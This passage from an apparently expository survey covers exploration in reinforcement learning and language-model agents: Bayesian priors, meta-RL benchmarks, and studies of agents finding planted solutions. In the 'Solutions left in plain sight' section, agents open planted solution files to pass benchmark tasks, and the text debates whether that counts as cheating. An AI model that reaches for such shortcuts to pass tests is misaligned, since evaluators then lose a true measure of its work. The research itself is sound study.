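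The simplified one-step method scored higher than the original in eight of ten groups of simulated tasks, which included walking robots, mazes and object manipulation. The paper reports the average gain as 24 per cent in one place and 1.4 times in another. Much of the improvement came from a few groups. The score rose from 246 to 645 on the four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 on the two-legged walker. Several differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Among the seven methods tested, the one-step method was best or close to best in five groups.

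These gains came from making the learning problem easier, not from covering more reward functions. The one-step method still compresses each reward function into a finite list of numbers, so it also cannot represent some of them.

### When a broad prior is safe

Low expected regret under a broad prior is a weaker guarantee for tasks with less weight. If the agent's expected regret is R and a task has weight w, its regret on that task is at most R/w, because regret is never negative. In the two-door corridor with ten openings and even odds, the Bayes-optimal agent has an expected regret of 3 coins, so its regret is at most 3/0.5 = 6 coins in either case. If the probability of a good door is only 0.05, the agent never tries the door. Its expected regret is then 2 coins, but its regret when the door is good is 40 coins, which equals the bound of 2/0.05.

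So a broad prior need not slow exploration much if it still favours the likely tasks. Suppose a coin is behind one of a thousand doors, and usually behind one of ten familiar ones. An agent that considers all the doors equally likely needs 500.5 tries on average, even when the coin is behind a familiar door. Another agent puts half its weight on the ten familiar doors and spreads the other half evenly over all thousand. It needs 5.5 tries on average if the coin is behind a familiar door and 505.5 if it is not, so covering every door barely lengthens its search. But the designer has to know which doors are familiar. Without that knowledge, an even spread has the advantage of not neglecting any door. It had the same advantage for the searcher without a memory, where the square-root rule worked only with the right probabilities.

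The harm from wasted tries also depends on how many steps the agent has. Wasting 495 tries matters little if the agent then collects a coin per step for a million steps, but it uses up almost all of a 500-step run.

More time does not help if the agent cannot recover from its mistakes. Suppose there are ten openings, the left door always holds 6 coins, and the right door either holds 10 every time or destroys the agent. Trying the right door is worthwhile only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.6. An agent trained mostly in harmless corridors might put this probability at 0.9 when it is really 0.5. It then opens the right door and averages 50 coins instead of 60. In the original corridor, where a bad door is merely empty, the same error would do no harm, because trying the right door is the better choice at either probability. An agent with the opposite error, wrongly believing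 that the door is deadly, may never open it and so never learn that it is safe, as under the dogmatic prior.

A broad prior is therefore safest when it still gives substantial weight to the likely tasks, mistakes are reversible, and the agent has time to learn from them and enough capacity to represent the important differences between tasks. A designer must know something about the tasks to check these conditions, although a broad prior was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

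## Experiments with agents trained on many tasks

A designer who cannot write down a prior over tasks may still be able to generate tasks. For example, a simulator can produce thousands of mazes without anyone calculating the probability of each, and an agent trained on them learns what they have in common. This method, called meta-reinforcement learning, in theory leads to Bayes-optimal exploration, with the simulator's distribution of mazes as the prior. Researchers have checked this on problems with known solutions, and have since tested how such agents behave with kinds of reward functions or environments they never trained on.

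### How sampled tasks stand in for a prior

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why the method should work. The method trains a neural network with a memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step. In each round of training, the computer draws a task at random, clears the memory, lets the network act for a fixed number of steps, and adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The network receives its observations, actions and rewards as input, but not the identity of the task.

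The total reward, averaged over many runs, estimates the expected total reward under the task distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises this expectation, so if training finds the best policy, it has found the Bayes-optimal one.

The network doesn't need to calculate a posterior, because it can learn the same probabilities from how often outcomes occur in its training runs. Suppose the right door yields a coin nine times in ten in half the training corridors, and one time in ten in the other half. Out of 1,000 runs in which the network opens the right door first, it finds a coin in 450 runs from good corridors and 50 from bad ones. If it opens the door again in those 500 runs, it finds a second coin in 410 of them. A network that learns how often a second coin follows a first will therefore predict one with probability 0.82, as Bayes' rule does.

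Learning to act is harder than learning to predict, because the value of an action depends on later actions that the network is still learning to choose. In one of Ortega and colleagues' training methods, the network starts with random actions, estimates the future reward from each, and gradually shifts towards the action with the highest estimate. In another, the designer knows the best policy for every training task and trains the network to imitate it. The second method produces Thompson sampling rather than Bayes-optimal behaviour, because the network learns to choose each action with the probability that it is the best.

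Ortega and colleagues write that a policy learned from reward is "tailored specifically to the given task distribution". As in exact planning, the objective does not reward information for its own sake. The argument also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it, and either assumption can fail.

### Checks against exact solutions

Early experiments used bandits because the Gittins index provides a standard for comparison. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network on bandits whose success rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the network's average total reward on 1,000 new bandits.

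| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network can score slightly above the Gittins index because the index is optimal for an unlimited number of pulls with discounted rewards, not for a fixed number, and Duan and colleagues used approximations to it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scores clearly below the index. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it then did as well as the index. So the network could represent a good policy, but training on reward had failed to find one.

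Duan and colleagues also tested the network on randomly generated decision processes with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes, it earned an average total reward of 156, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes, it earned 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed method. They think the network did better in the short runs because it exploited sooner. Describing one of these processes takes 140 numbers, and ten episodes are too few to estimate them well, so a good agent should not spend long trying to do so.

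Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with optimal solutions on fourteen small problems, four of them two-armed bandits. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents, and networks that started from different random weights behaved alike. In a bandit with successes and failures, an optimal agent only has to remember how many of each it has had from each arm. Mikulik and colleagues could translate a network's memory into such summaries with little loss. Translating the summaries back into the network's memory was less accurate, probably because the networks store details that don't matter, such as the order of heads and tails in a series of coin flips.

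These problems are tiny, and Mikulik and colleagues warn that in harder ones the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge on it. Networks also learn behavior suited to the length of their training sequences. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that several kinds of network made worse predictions on sequences longer than those in training.

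### Exploring during training

An agent trained on reward can learn to explore only if exploring sometimes increases its reward during training. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a treasure hidden in tall grass. The agent can search the grass, or it can climb a mountain, see the treasure from the top and walk straight to it. Climbing is the better strategy, but agents trained with earlier methods often failed to learn it. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the view gets no extra reward from climbing, so training doesn't reinforce the climb.

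The HyperX method adds two reward bonuses during training, one for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief and one for situations in which the network predicts rewards or dynamics badly. The designer reduces both bonuses as training goes on, so the finished agent maximises only the task's reward. The bonuses encourage exploration during training, when lost reward doesn't matter, to produce an agent that seeks information only when this leads to more reward.

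### Learned curiosity

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and learned the bonus through training. A separate reward network takes the agent's whole history as input and produces an artificial reward at each step. The agent begins each *lifetime*, a series of episodes with one task, by acting at random, and learns only from the artificial reward. Training adjusts the reward network so that agents collect as much real reward as possible over their lifetimes. Only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next.

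In an environment called Empty Rooms, the agent has 200 episodes to find and revisit an invisible goal somewhere in four rooms. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back to it in later episodes. New agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the real reward alone or with a standard bonus for rarely visited places. Standard curiosity bonuses also got agents to explore, but kept distracting them after they had found the goal.

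A second environment, Random ABC, has three objects whose values change from one lifetime to the next. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Reaching any object ends the episode, and a lifetime has 50 episodes. An agent that always goes to C averages 0.25 per episode, while one that tries both A and C averages about 0.40 once it settles on the better one. The learned reward led agents to follow the second strategy almost exactly and discouraged them from visiting B.

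B and C are equally uncertain at the start, since each has a range of 0.5, so a drive to gain information would apply equally to both. With its learned curiosity, the agent treats them differently because finding out B's exact value could never change what it should do. Decision theory predicts this difference, which emerged from training without anyone building it in.

In a version with a key, the agent had to pick up the key before it could open any of three boxes. This version had more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the real reward never opened a box, while those trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap, which made the agent's behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt. The reward network needed the history of earlier episodes to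 do these things well. In three of the four environments, it also did worse if it was scored on single episodes during training, because an episode in which the agent tries a bad object and learns from it then counts only as a loss.

The learned reward still worked for agents with reversed controls, for agents that could also move diagonally, and for agents with a different learning algorithm. A network trained by Duan and colleagues' method did better than agents using the learned reward with the original controls, but did badly with reversed ones. This need not be a failure of exploration, because the network may still have been choosing actions that would have led to A and C under the original controls. None of these tests changed the range of values that each object could have. If B became the best object, agents guided by the same learned reward would presumably keep avoiding it.

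### Missing the coins or ignoring them

An agent that scores badly on an unfamiliar task may never have come across what it needed, or it may have come across it and failed to use it. The total reward doesn't show which. Suppose the best of nine rooms holds 8 coins per step. The agent looks into several rooms, the best of which holds 5, and then settles in a room that holds 2. It is 6 coins per step short of the best possible. Half of this shortfall is due to rooms it never saw, and half to ignoring what it did see. In symbols,

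V* − V = (V* − V_D) + (V_D − V)

V* is the best reward available in the task, V is the reward the agent gets after exploring, and V_D is the highest expected reward anyone could get by acting on the agent's records D. The first bracket is the loss from exploration, and the second is the loss from how the agent uses its records, including any loss caused by a lack of skill in getting to the right room.

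Calculating V_D generally requires a prior, because a room the agent never saw might be better than any it has seen. In the example, V_D is 5 only if unseen rooms hold fewer than 5 coins on average. A loss from exploration isn't always a mistake, since even a Bayes-optimal agent leaves rooms unopened when time is short.

### Varying the map and the coins separately

Most experiments in meta-reinforcement learning vary rewards and dynamics together, or vary only one of them. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues varied them separately in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They compared an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent, based on Duan and colleagues' method, with a behaviour foundation model, which trains without rewards.

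A behaviour foundation model normally needs a large set of states labelled with rewards before it can select a behaviour. Grigsby and colleagues instead had it infer the reward function while acting, using a technique that Thomas Rupf and others proposed in 2025. The technique applies Thompson sampling to the reward function only. The model keeps a probability distribution over the weights that link its features to the reward and updates it after every reward. At each step, it samples one set of weights and follows the behaviour suited to them.

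Their first test environment, ColorGrid, is a square grid in which every cell gives a different reward. The agent should find the best cell and stay there. A hidden permutation relabels the cells, so the agent doesn't see its true position, and moving to the next cell appears to take it somewhere unrelated. Each permutation is a different environment, and each set of cell rewards is a different reward function. In the nine-by-nine version, the agent gets six episodes of 80 steps in each task. Both kinds of agent learned from records of random movement.

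The meta-reinforcement learning agent did well on its training tasks, but it had to train on many reward functions before it did well on new tasks. Training in more environments also helped. The gap between its performance on training and test tasks closed only when the training set varied in both reward functions and environments.

The theory explains why. Suppose the training set has one environment and ten reward functions. The cell values are random decimals, so the first reward the agent gets almost always reveals which of the ten it faces. A Bayes-optimal agent for this training set would look at one cell and then go to the best cell of the grid it had recognised. In a new grid it would look at far too few cells and head for the wrong one. Grigsby and colleagues say that such an agent has an incentive to learn a narrow prior over reward functions. If it does, exploration itself fails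 to transfer. The scores alone don't prove this, but a count of the cells the agent visited before it settled on one would.

The behaviour foundation model showed the opposite pattern. In a single environment, it adapted to new reward functions about as well as to those in the training set, as expected, because it had used neither in training. It adapted slowly, though, and had only just stopped improving by the end of the sixth episode. With several training environments, its performance collapsed. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues argue in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundational Models to Unseen Dynamics* that a model trained on mixed dynamics averages over the possible futures, and that its policies interfere with one another. For example, if the same door leads to a kitchen in half the training houses and to a cellar in the rest, the model plans as if the door led partly to each.

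Grigsby and colleagues fixed this by adding a network that estimates the current dynamics from the agent's recent movements. In ColorGrid, the fixed model adapted across environments again and improved as the number of training tasks grew. They also tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded human movements in varying wind and gravity. The average error in joint positions was 117 for a model trained without these variations, 133 for one trained with them, and 122 for one that also estimated the dynamics. Estimating the dynamics recovered about 70 per cent of the lost accuracy. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that memory improved agents of this kind when states, rewards or a change in dynamics were partly hidden.

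### One agent with three modes

Grigsby and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a single agent, MetaBFM. When it chooses an action, it maximises

(1 − α) · Q_SF + α · Q_R

Q_SF is the future reward that the behaviour foundation model predicts for its current guess at the reward function. Q_R is a second estimate, which learns from a mixture of (1 − β) parts novelty and β parts task reward. The novelty reward is high in places the agent hasn't yet visited during its current series of episodes, and where it predicts the dynamics badly. During training α and β take many values, and afterwards the user can set them. This gives three main modes:

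- *reward inference* (α = 0, β = 0), in which the agent estimates the reward function and acts on its guess
- *exploring* (α = 1, β = 0), in which it seeks novelty and ignores the task's reward
- *reward-following* (α = 1, β = 1), which is ordinary meta-reinforcement learning

The exploring mode is a reward-independent exploration drive that the user can switch on and off. In a five-by-five ColorGrid where few cells gave reward, an agent that started with a high α covered more of the grid and estimated the rewards better. After switching to act on that estimate, it outperformed an agent that had relied on reward inference throughout. This supports exploring without regard to reward for a limited period, when mistakes are harmless and the agent doesn't yet know which cells matter. The user still has to decide when to switch, and Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose α and β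 for a new task is unsolved.

### The missing quadrant

In the Wind environment, the agent is a point on a plane that has to reach a hidden goal while an unknown wind pushes it. The goals lie on a circle around the starting point. The training set had 80 winds and 80 goals, but no goals in the upper left quarter of the circle. On new tasks with goals in the other three quarters, MetaBFM in reward-following mode nearly matched the ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent. On goals in the missing quarter, reward inference did much better than the ordinary agent.

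The ordinary agent probably fails here because it doesn't use the information it receives. The reward at each step is e^(−distance), plus a bonus at the goal, so the agent could infer its distance from the goal from any reward. All goals are equally distant from the starting point, but a few short moves in different directions would be enough to locate the right one, and an agent can hardly avoid making such moves. During training, however, the goal was never in the upper left, so the network had no chance to learn how to respond to rewards that indicate a goal there.

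Reward inference succeeded but was far from Bayes-optimal. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although the agent had trained on series of only three. An agent with a uniform prior over the whole circle could reach the goal in its first episode. It could learn the wind from one step and locate the goal in a few more, and even against the strongest wind the journey takes at most about 50 of the episode's 75 steps.

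### Crouching and walking backwards

In the Walker test, MetaBFM trained on 10,000 versions of a simulated two-legged robot, with different body shapes, joints, motors and ground friction, but always with the same reward, for walking forwards. Grigsby and colleagues then tested it on new bodies with six reward functions. On walking, reward-following mode did about as well as the ordinary agent, and reward inference was noticeably worse. Reward-following mode also handled standing and running, which resemble walking. For walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch, the ordinary agent did not follow the new rewards, while reward inference kept improving long after the two episodes it had trained for.

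These new behaviours require different amounts of exploration. The reward for walking backwards is zero for a robot that walks forwards at one metre per second, half the maximum for one that stands still, and the maximum for one that walks backwards at that speed. A robot that slows down for any reason therefore gets immediate evidence that it should change direction, and if it continues to walk forwards, it is failing to use that evidence. For crouching, the robot has to lower its torso to between 0.6 and 0.9 metres, and the reward fades over a margin of 0.2 metres outside that range. A robot that stands at the trained height of 1.2 metres is beyond this margin, so it gets little sign that it should go lower. It has to try crouching first, so it could fail because it doesn't explore enough, because it doesn't use what it finds, or both.

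Reward inference has an advantage mostly unrelated to how it explores at test time. Its training included many artificial reward functions and a novelty reward, so it had already practised movements other than walking. The ordinary agent may never have learned to crouch, and if so, information about the reward would not make up for that.

### A robot arm with an unfamiliar goal

MetaWorld has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table, such as pressing buttons and opening doors. Agents train on 45 of them, each with 100 variations, and the other five are for testing. Grigsby and colleagues hid the goal position, so the agent had to infer both the kind of task and the exact goal. On the 45 training tasks, MetaBFM's reward-following mode did about as well as the ordinary agent. The exploring mode kept reaching new parts of the table in every episode, while the reward-following mode mostly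 repeated its first attempt.

On the five held-out tasks, both reward-following and reward inference failed. For reward inference, the researchers varied the assumed noise in the rewards, which controls how long the agent keeps trying different guesses. On the training tasks, low assumed noise made the agent settle on a guess early and stop improving. Higher values made it do worse in its second episode but let it improve for 25 episodes. On the held-out tasks, success stayed close to zero at every setting.

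That result is hard to interpret. The arm may never have moved the objects in the required way, which would be a failure of exploration. It may have done so by accident but been unable to repeat it, or the features may have been unable to express the new reward function. More patience in guessing would not solve this last problem, and it would not help if the agent had no suitable behaviour to choose from.

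The researchers therefore tried an easier test. They kept all 50 environments but rewarded the agent only for moving the gripper to a hidden point. They chose points that the exploring mode had already reached, so each target required only a familiar movement. Reward inference kept improving well beyond the two episodes of its training, while the success rates of the other two modes stayed near chance.

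In the exploring mode, the agent ignores the task's reward, so it has no reason to stop at the target even if it passes through it. The mode's low success rate is therefore not evidence of poor exploration. The reward-following mode's failure is more informative. The reward rises steadily as the gripper gets closer to the target, so even a single sweep of the arm gives many clues about where the target is. As in Wind, the agent probably had enough information and didn't use it. Because of how the targets were chosen, this test also cannot reveal places that the exploring mode fails to reach. All the MetaWorld results come from a single training run, so small differences between the modes could be due to chance.

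### Better results with visible goals

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on kinds of MetaWorld task that were not in the training set. The agent, whose memory keeps learning during each episode, succeeded in more than half of its attempts. But in these tests it could see the goal's coordinates and only had to work out what kind of task it faced, so the results don't contradict Grigsby and colleagues' failure with hidden goals.

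A further experiment suggests that the visible goals made exploration less important. When Najar and colleagues switched off learning within episodes, success hardly changed on the version with ten training tasks, but it fell sharply in a maze where the agent gets a reward only at the goal and in a pushing task with a hidden goal.

In the maze, they measured exploration separately from success:

| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps until success or the end |
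|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |

The other two agents use a different type of memory based on transformers, the kind of network behind language models. An overlap of 1 means that the agent visited exactly the same places in one episode as in the one before. This is a failure of exploration if the agent hasn't found the goal, but once it has, it should repeat the route, so it would be better to measure overlap only up to the first success. These results also don't show whether exploration transfers to new kinds of reward, because the reward was always at a single goal.

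### How to tell the failures apart

One way to test an agent's exploration separately from its use of what it finds is to let it explore a new task for a few episodes, then give everything it observed to a separate program known to be good at turning such records into a policy. If the program does well, the agent explored well enough, and any poor performance by the agent came from how it used the results. If the program does badly, the records probably lacked something important.

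One could also give the agent records from a good explorer and see whether it can use them. The results would be harder to interpret, because a network may mishandle records unlike any it would have gathered itself. Duan and colleagues' imitation test avoids this difficulty by training the network on the choices of a near-optimal agent, to check whether it can represent good behaviour at all.

MetaBFM is well suited to swapping because a user can change its mode mid-task. In the hidden-point test, the reward-following mode could control the arm for the first two episodes, and reward inference could then take over, using the records from those episodes. If reward inference quickly reached the target, the first two episodes must have contained enough information to find it. The five-by-five ColorGrid test already makes such a swap, with the exploring mode going first. For the five held-out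 manipulation tasks, one could check whether the arm ever completed the task by accident in the exploring mode's runs. If it never did, the first thing to try would be better exploration.

Testing whether exploration depends on reward requires a different experiment. One could train several agents in the same environments with different families of reward functions, then put them all in a new environment that gives no reward and compare where they go. Agents with a reward-independent drive would search in the same way, but Zheng, Oh and colleagues' results suggest that agents trained for reward would search differently. If the ranges of B's and C's values were swapped, the same training should produce agents that try B and avoid C.

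## Tests of language-model agents

Language models have far broader training than the agents in those experiments. A model first learns to predict nearly every kind of text that people write, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and use tools. A *language-model agent* runs such a model in a loop where the model reads the result of its last command, writes out some reasoning and issues another command. If broad training were enough to produce general exploration, these agents should show it.

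There is reason to doubt that language-model agents will explore Bayes-optimally. Meta-reinforcement learning approximates Bayes-optimal exploration because the network's choices affect its reward during training. Learning to predict text doesn't train exploration in this way, because the model's predictions don't change which word comes next. An agent's exploration habits probably come more from its later training, which is much narrower.

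### Solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task in a place where the agent was likely to come across it. The tasks were command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), repairs to real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified), and chores such as managing email and calendars through simulated apps (AppWorld). In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was available through an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

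An agent counted as having seen the solution if the file name or the help entry appeared in its output. It counted as having used the solution if it issued any command that mentioned the solution, so opening the file was enough. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent saw the solution, then the percentage in which it used it.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
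| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2, 37.1 | 98.2, 17.4 | 97.5, 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6, 49.9 | 53.4, 5.9 | 100.0, 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 79.7, 50.3 | 93.9, 14.8 | 90.8, 6.3 |

The solutions did little to improve gpt-oss-120b's results because it so often did not use them. Its success rate rose from 44.5 to 55.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5 to 43.1 per cent on AppWorld and from 45.9 to 46.9 per cent on SWE-Bench.

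Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. On SWE-Bench and AppWorld, the agents ignored well over half. On Terminal-Bench, however, GLM-4.7 and Command A used the solution in about 63 per cent of the runs in which they saw it, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 46 per cent. All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Effort, tools and instructions

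On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 per cent of runs at low reasoning effort, 28 per cent at medium and 37 per cent at high. This was partly because it saw the file more often, but the share of seen solutions that it used also rose, from 18 to 46 per cent. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any level of effort.

By contrast, Engländer and colleagues found that agents used solutions less often on SWE-Bench when they had a file-editing tool as well as a command line. This held in all four pairings of a model with a control program, with the rate falling from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent of runs in one pairing and from 21.5 to 19.0 per cent in another. They suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away, whereas an agent without one has to look around first. But the editor also made agents more successful at the ordinary task.

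Instructions also mattered when they were specific. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23 per cent of runs with a basic prompt and 29 per cent when the prompt told it to explore before acting. Adding "Be curious" raised the rate to only 30 per cent. Telling the model to examine every file it discovered raised the rate to 37 per cent, and also gave the best results on the original tasks without solutions.

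### Does curiosity transfer?

To study the effect of training data, Engländer and colleagues trained separate copies of Command A on terminal tasks, software repairs and AppWorld tasks. The examples came from gpt-oss-120b, which attempted each task five times. The researchers kept only the shortest successful attempt, which tends to remove detours.

| Tested on | Trained on | Saw it (%) | Used it (%) | Used it when seen (%) |
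|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal tasks | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repairs | 72.9 | 47.5 | 65 |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld tasks | 65.2 | 40.8 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench | Software repairs | 93.0 | 21.5 | 23 |
| SWE-Bench | Terminal tasks | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | AppWorld tasks | 98.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| AppWorld | Terminal tasks | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

Under the heading "Curiosity does not transfer across domains", they compare the models trained on terminal tasks and software repairs, and report that each did better in its own domain. The Terminal-Bench figures hardly support the heading. The model trained on software repairs used the solution in 47.5 per cent of runs, against 50.3 for the one trained on terminal tasks, but only because it saw the file less often. Once it had seen the file, it was slightly more likely than the other model to use it. The gap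 on SWE-Bench is larger, with 14.8 per cent for the model trained on terminal tasks against 21.5 for the one trained on software repairs, but it comes from a single training run.

On AppWorld, the model trained elsewhere did better than the one trained on AppWorld. Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow training suppresses curiosity, since they regard AppWorld's tasks as a small subset of the kinds in Terminal-Bench. Their interpretation is plausible, although both models' rates are very low.

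They also found that a copy with only general training in tool use solved about 5 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks, and they attribute the other copies' curiosity to task-specific training. If they are right, the 47.5 per cent achieved by the model trained on software repairs is a case of transfer. The test environment makes more difference than the training data. The model trained on terminal tasks used 63 per cent of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench, 16 per cent on SWE-Bench and 7 per cent on AppWorld. These differences are hard to reconcile with a single general level of curiosity.

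### Incurious, or just doing the job

An agent might not use a solution it has seen because it suspects a trap, because it thinks copying would be cheating, or because training has taught it to do the task in the usual way. Engländer and colleagues checked for suspicion in runs where the agents saw the solution but never used it. They had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting, and it found no case of suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50 per cent of these runs, mentioned it and moved on in 45 per cent, and stated a preference for its own approach in 5 per cent. On SWE-Bench, it never mentioned the solution in 97 per cent of them.

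This is good evidence against suspicion, at least of the kind that an agent writes down. It is much weaker evidence against a trained habit, because an agent acting from habit has no reason to write anything. An agent might also be reluctant to cheat without saying so, but a test with a different file name counts against that explanation. When the researchers called the file README.md, a common name that doesn't suggest cheating, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs, almost the same share as before.

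The prompts help separate the remaining explanations. The SWE-Bench prompt told the agent to read the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the source and test the repair. The AppWorld prompt told it to complete the task through the apps. An agent that followed either prompt closely could ignore a stray solution without showing a troubling lack of curiosity. But the main Terminal-Bench runs used the prompt that told the agent to examine every file it discovered. Following that prompt would have meant opening the solution, so the failure in those runs looks more like inattention.

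The agents could use the solutions once their attention was drawn to them. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it first encountered the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, its use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 per cent. When the task prompt included an instruction to find and run the file, the model did so in 95 per cent of runs and solved 82 per cent of the tasks.

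Whatever the cause, the agent gives up reward by ignoring the file. It solves 44.5 per cent of the tasks without a solution, so a genuine solution could raise its success rate by up to 37 percentage points, and looking takes one command. Even if the agent thought that only one such file in ten was genuine, looking would raise its expected success rate by almost 4 points. Ignoring the file makes sense only under a prior that gives almost no chance of finding a solution there. Training may well have produced something like that prior. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the agents' training examples never contradict the expert's plan, so a model learns to fetch the information it expects and not to notice anything else. They tried three kinds of training to correct this, including one in which files vanished and reappeared during a task, and none increased the use of solutions.

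Investigating doesn't always help, however. When the researchers encrypted the solution and left instructions for decoding it, gpt-oss-120b solved 38 per cent of the tasks, fewer than with no solution. Solution injection also involves only information that would help with the task, so it does not test whether an agent would open files that could not help it, as one with a reward-independent drive would.

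### Learning over several attempts

Other experiments show that training can make language models explore better. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each task. After a failure the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and then started again from the same position with its notes. Their method, LaMer, trains the model to maximise

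R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards from the three attempts and γ is usually 0.6. Success therefore counts 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, and a failed attempt can be worthwhile if the model learns enough from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt as a separate run. The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary method in three environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, MineSweeper requires the player to uncover a board without hitting hidden mines, and Webshop is a simulated online shop. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

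| Environment | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Ordinary with notes, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the ordinary model that also had notes from earlier attempts. LaMer scores 8 points higher than that model on Sokoban, 14 points higher on MineSweeper and 15 points higher on Webshop.

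On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and better over three, as expected of an agent that gives up early reward for information. Under the formula, with a success worth 1, LaMer scores about 0.60 on MineSweeper and the ordinary model without notes scores about 0.54. On the first attempt alone, the ordinary model is better by 8 points. But when Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer was also better on the first attempt, by 47.7 to 39.1 per cent.

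Only part of the improvement comes from exploration in the sense of discovering hidden facts. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the model must be learning from its own failed plans. Variety is also not the same as exploration, since the untrained model produced the most varied attempts and solved the fewest tasks.

To test transfer, Jiang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. LaMer solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2 per cent of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary training. These gains are substantial, but cooling an object is a lot like heating one, which was in the training set, and the rooms and commands were of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues claim transfer only to harder versions of an environment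 and to fairly similar domains. They did not test transfer between very different tasks, such as from MineSweeper to shopping.

### Learning to ask good questions

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tested transfer between more varied tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, now a very weak model, on ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, murder mysteries and customer service. In every group, the agent has to gather information before it can succeed. The researchers had the model attempt each task many times, trained it on its successes, and then trained it to prefer its quickest success to a worse attempt. After about 22,500 examples, its average success rate across the ten groups had risen by 47 per cent of its starting value.

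They then left one group of tasks at a time out of training and tested the model on that group. Performance improved on all the groups whose results they show, though only slightly on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a bandit task, the model had 20 free pulls and then had to name the best arm. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent.

Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better exploration, because an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure and several of the other groups required the same format. Tajwar and colleagues also tried a standard bandit in which every pull counts towards the score. The trained model did better than the original when there were few arms, but its advantage disappeared as the number of arms grew. So it had learned something useful about gathering information, but not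 a general way to balance exploring and exploiting.

Tajwar and colleagues explain that "curious" in their title means gathering only the information that a task requires, rather than earning a bonus for learning whatever there is to know. They are therefore not trying to teach a drive that is independent of reward.

Tajwar and colleagues, like Engländer and colleagues, favoured short successful attempts when choosing training examples, but the two groups probably taught their models different habits. Even the quickest win at twenty questions usually includes several informative questions, whereas the quickest success on an ordinary programming task may involve little exploration. More text also did not make up for a lack of suitable tasks. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations, it got worse at all the tasks.

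### Newer models

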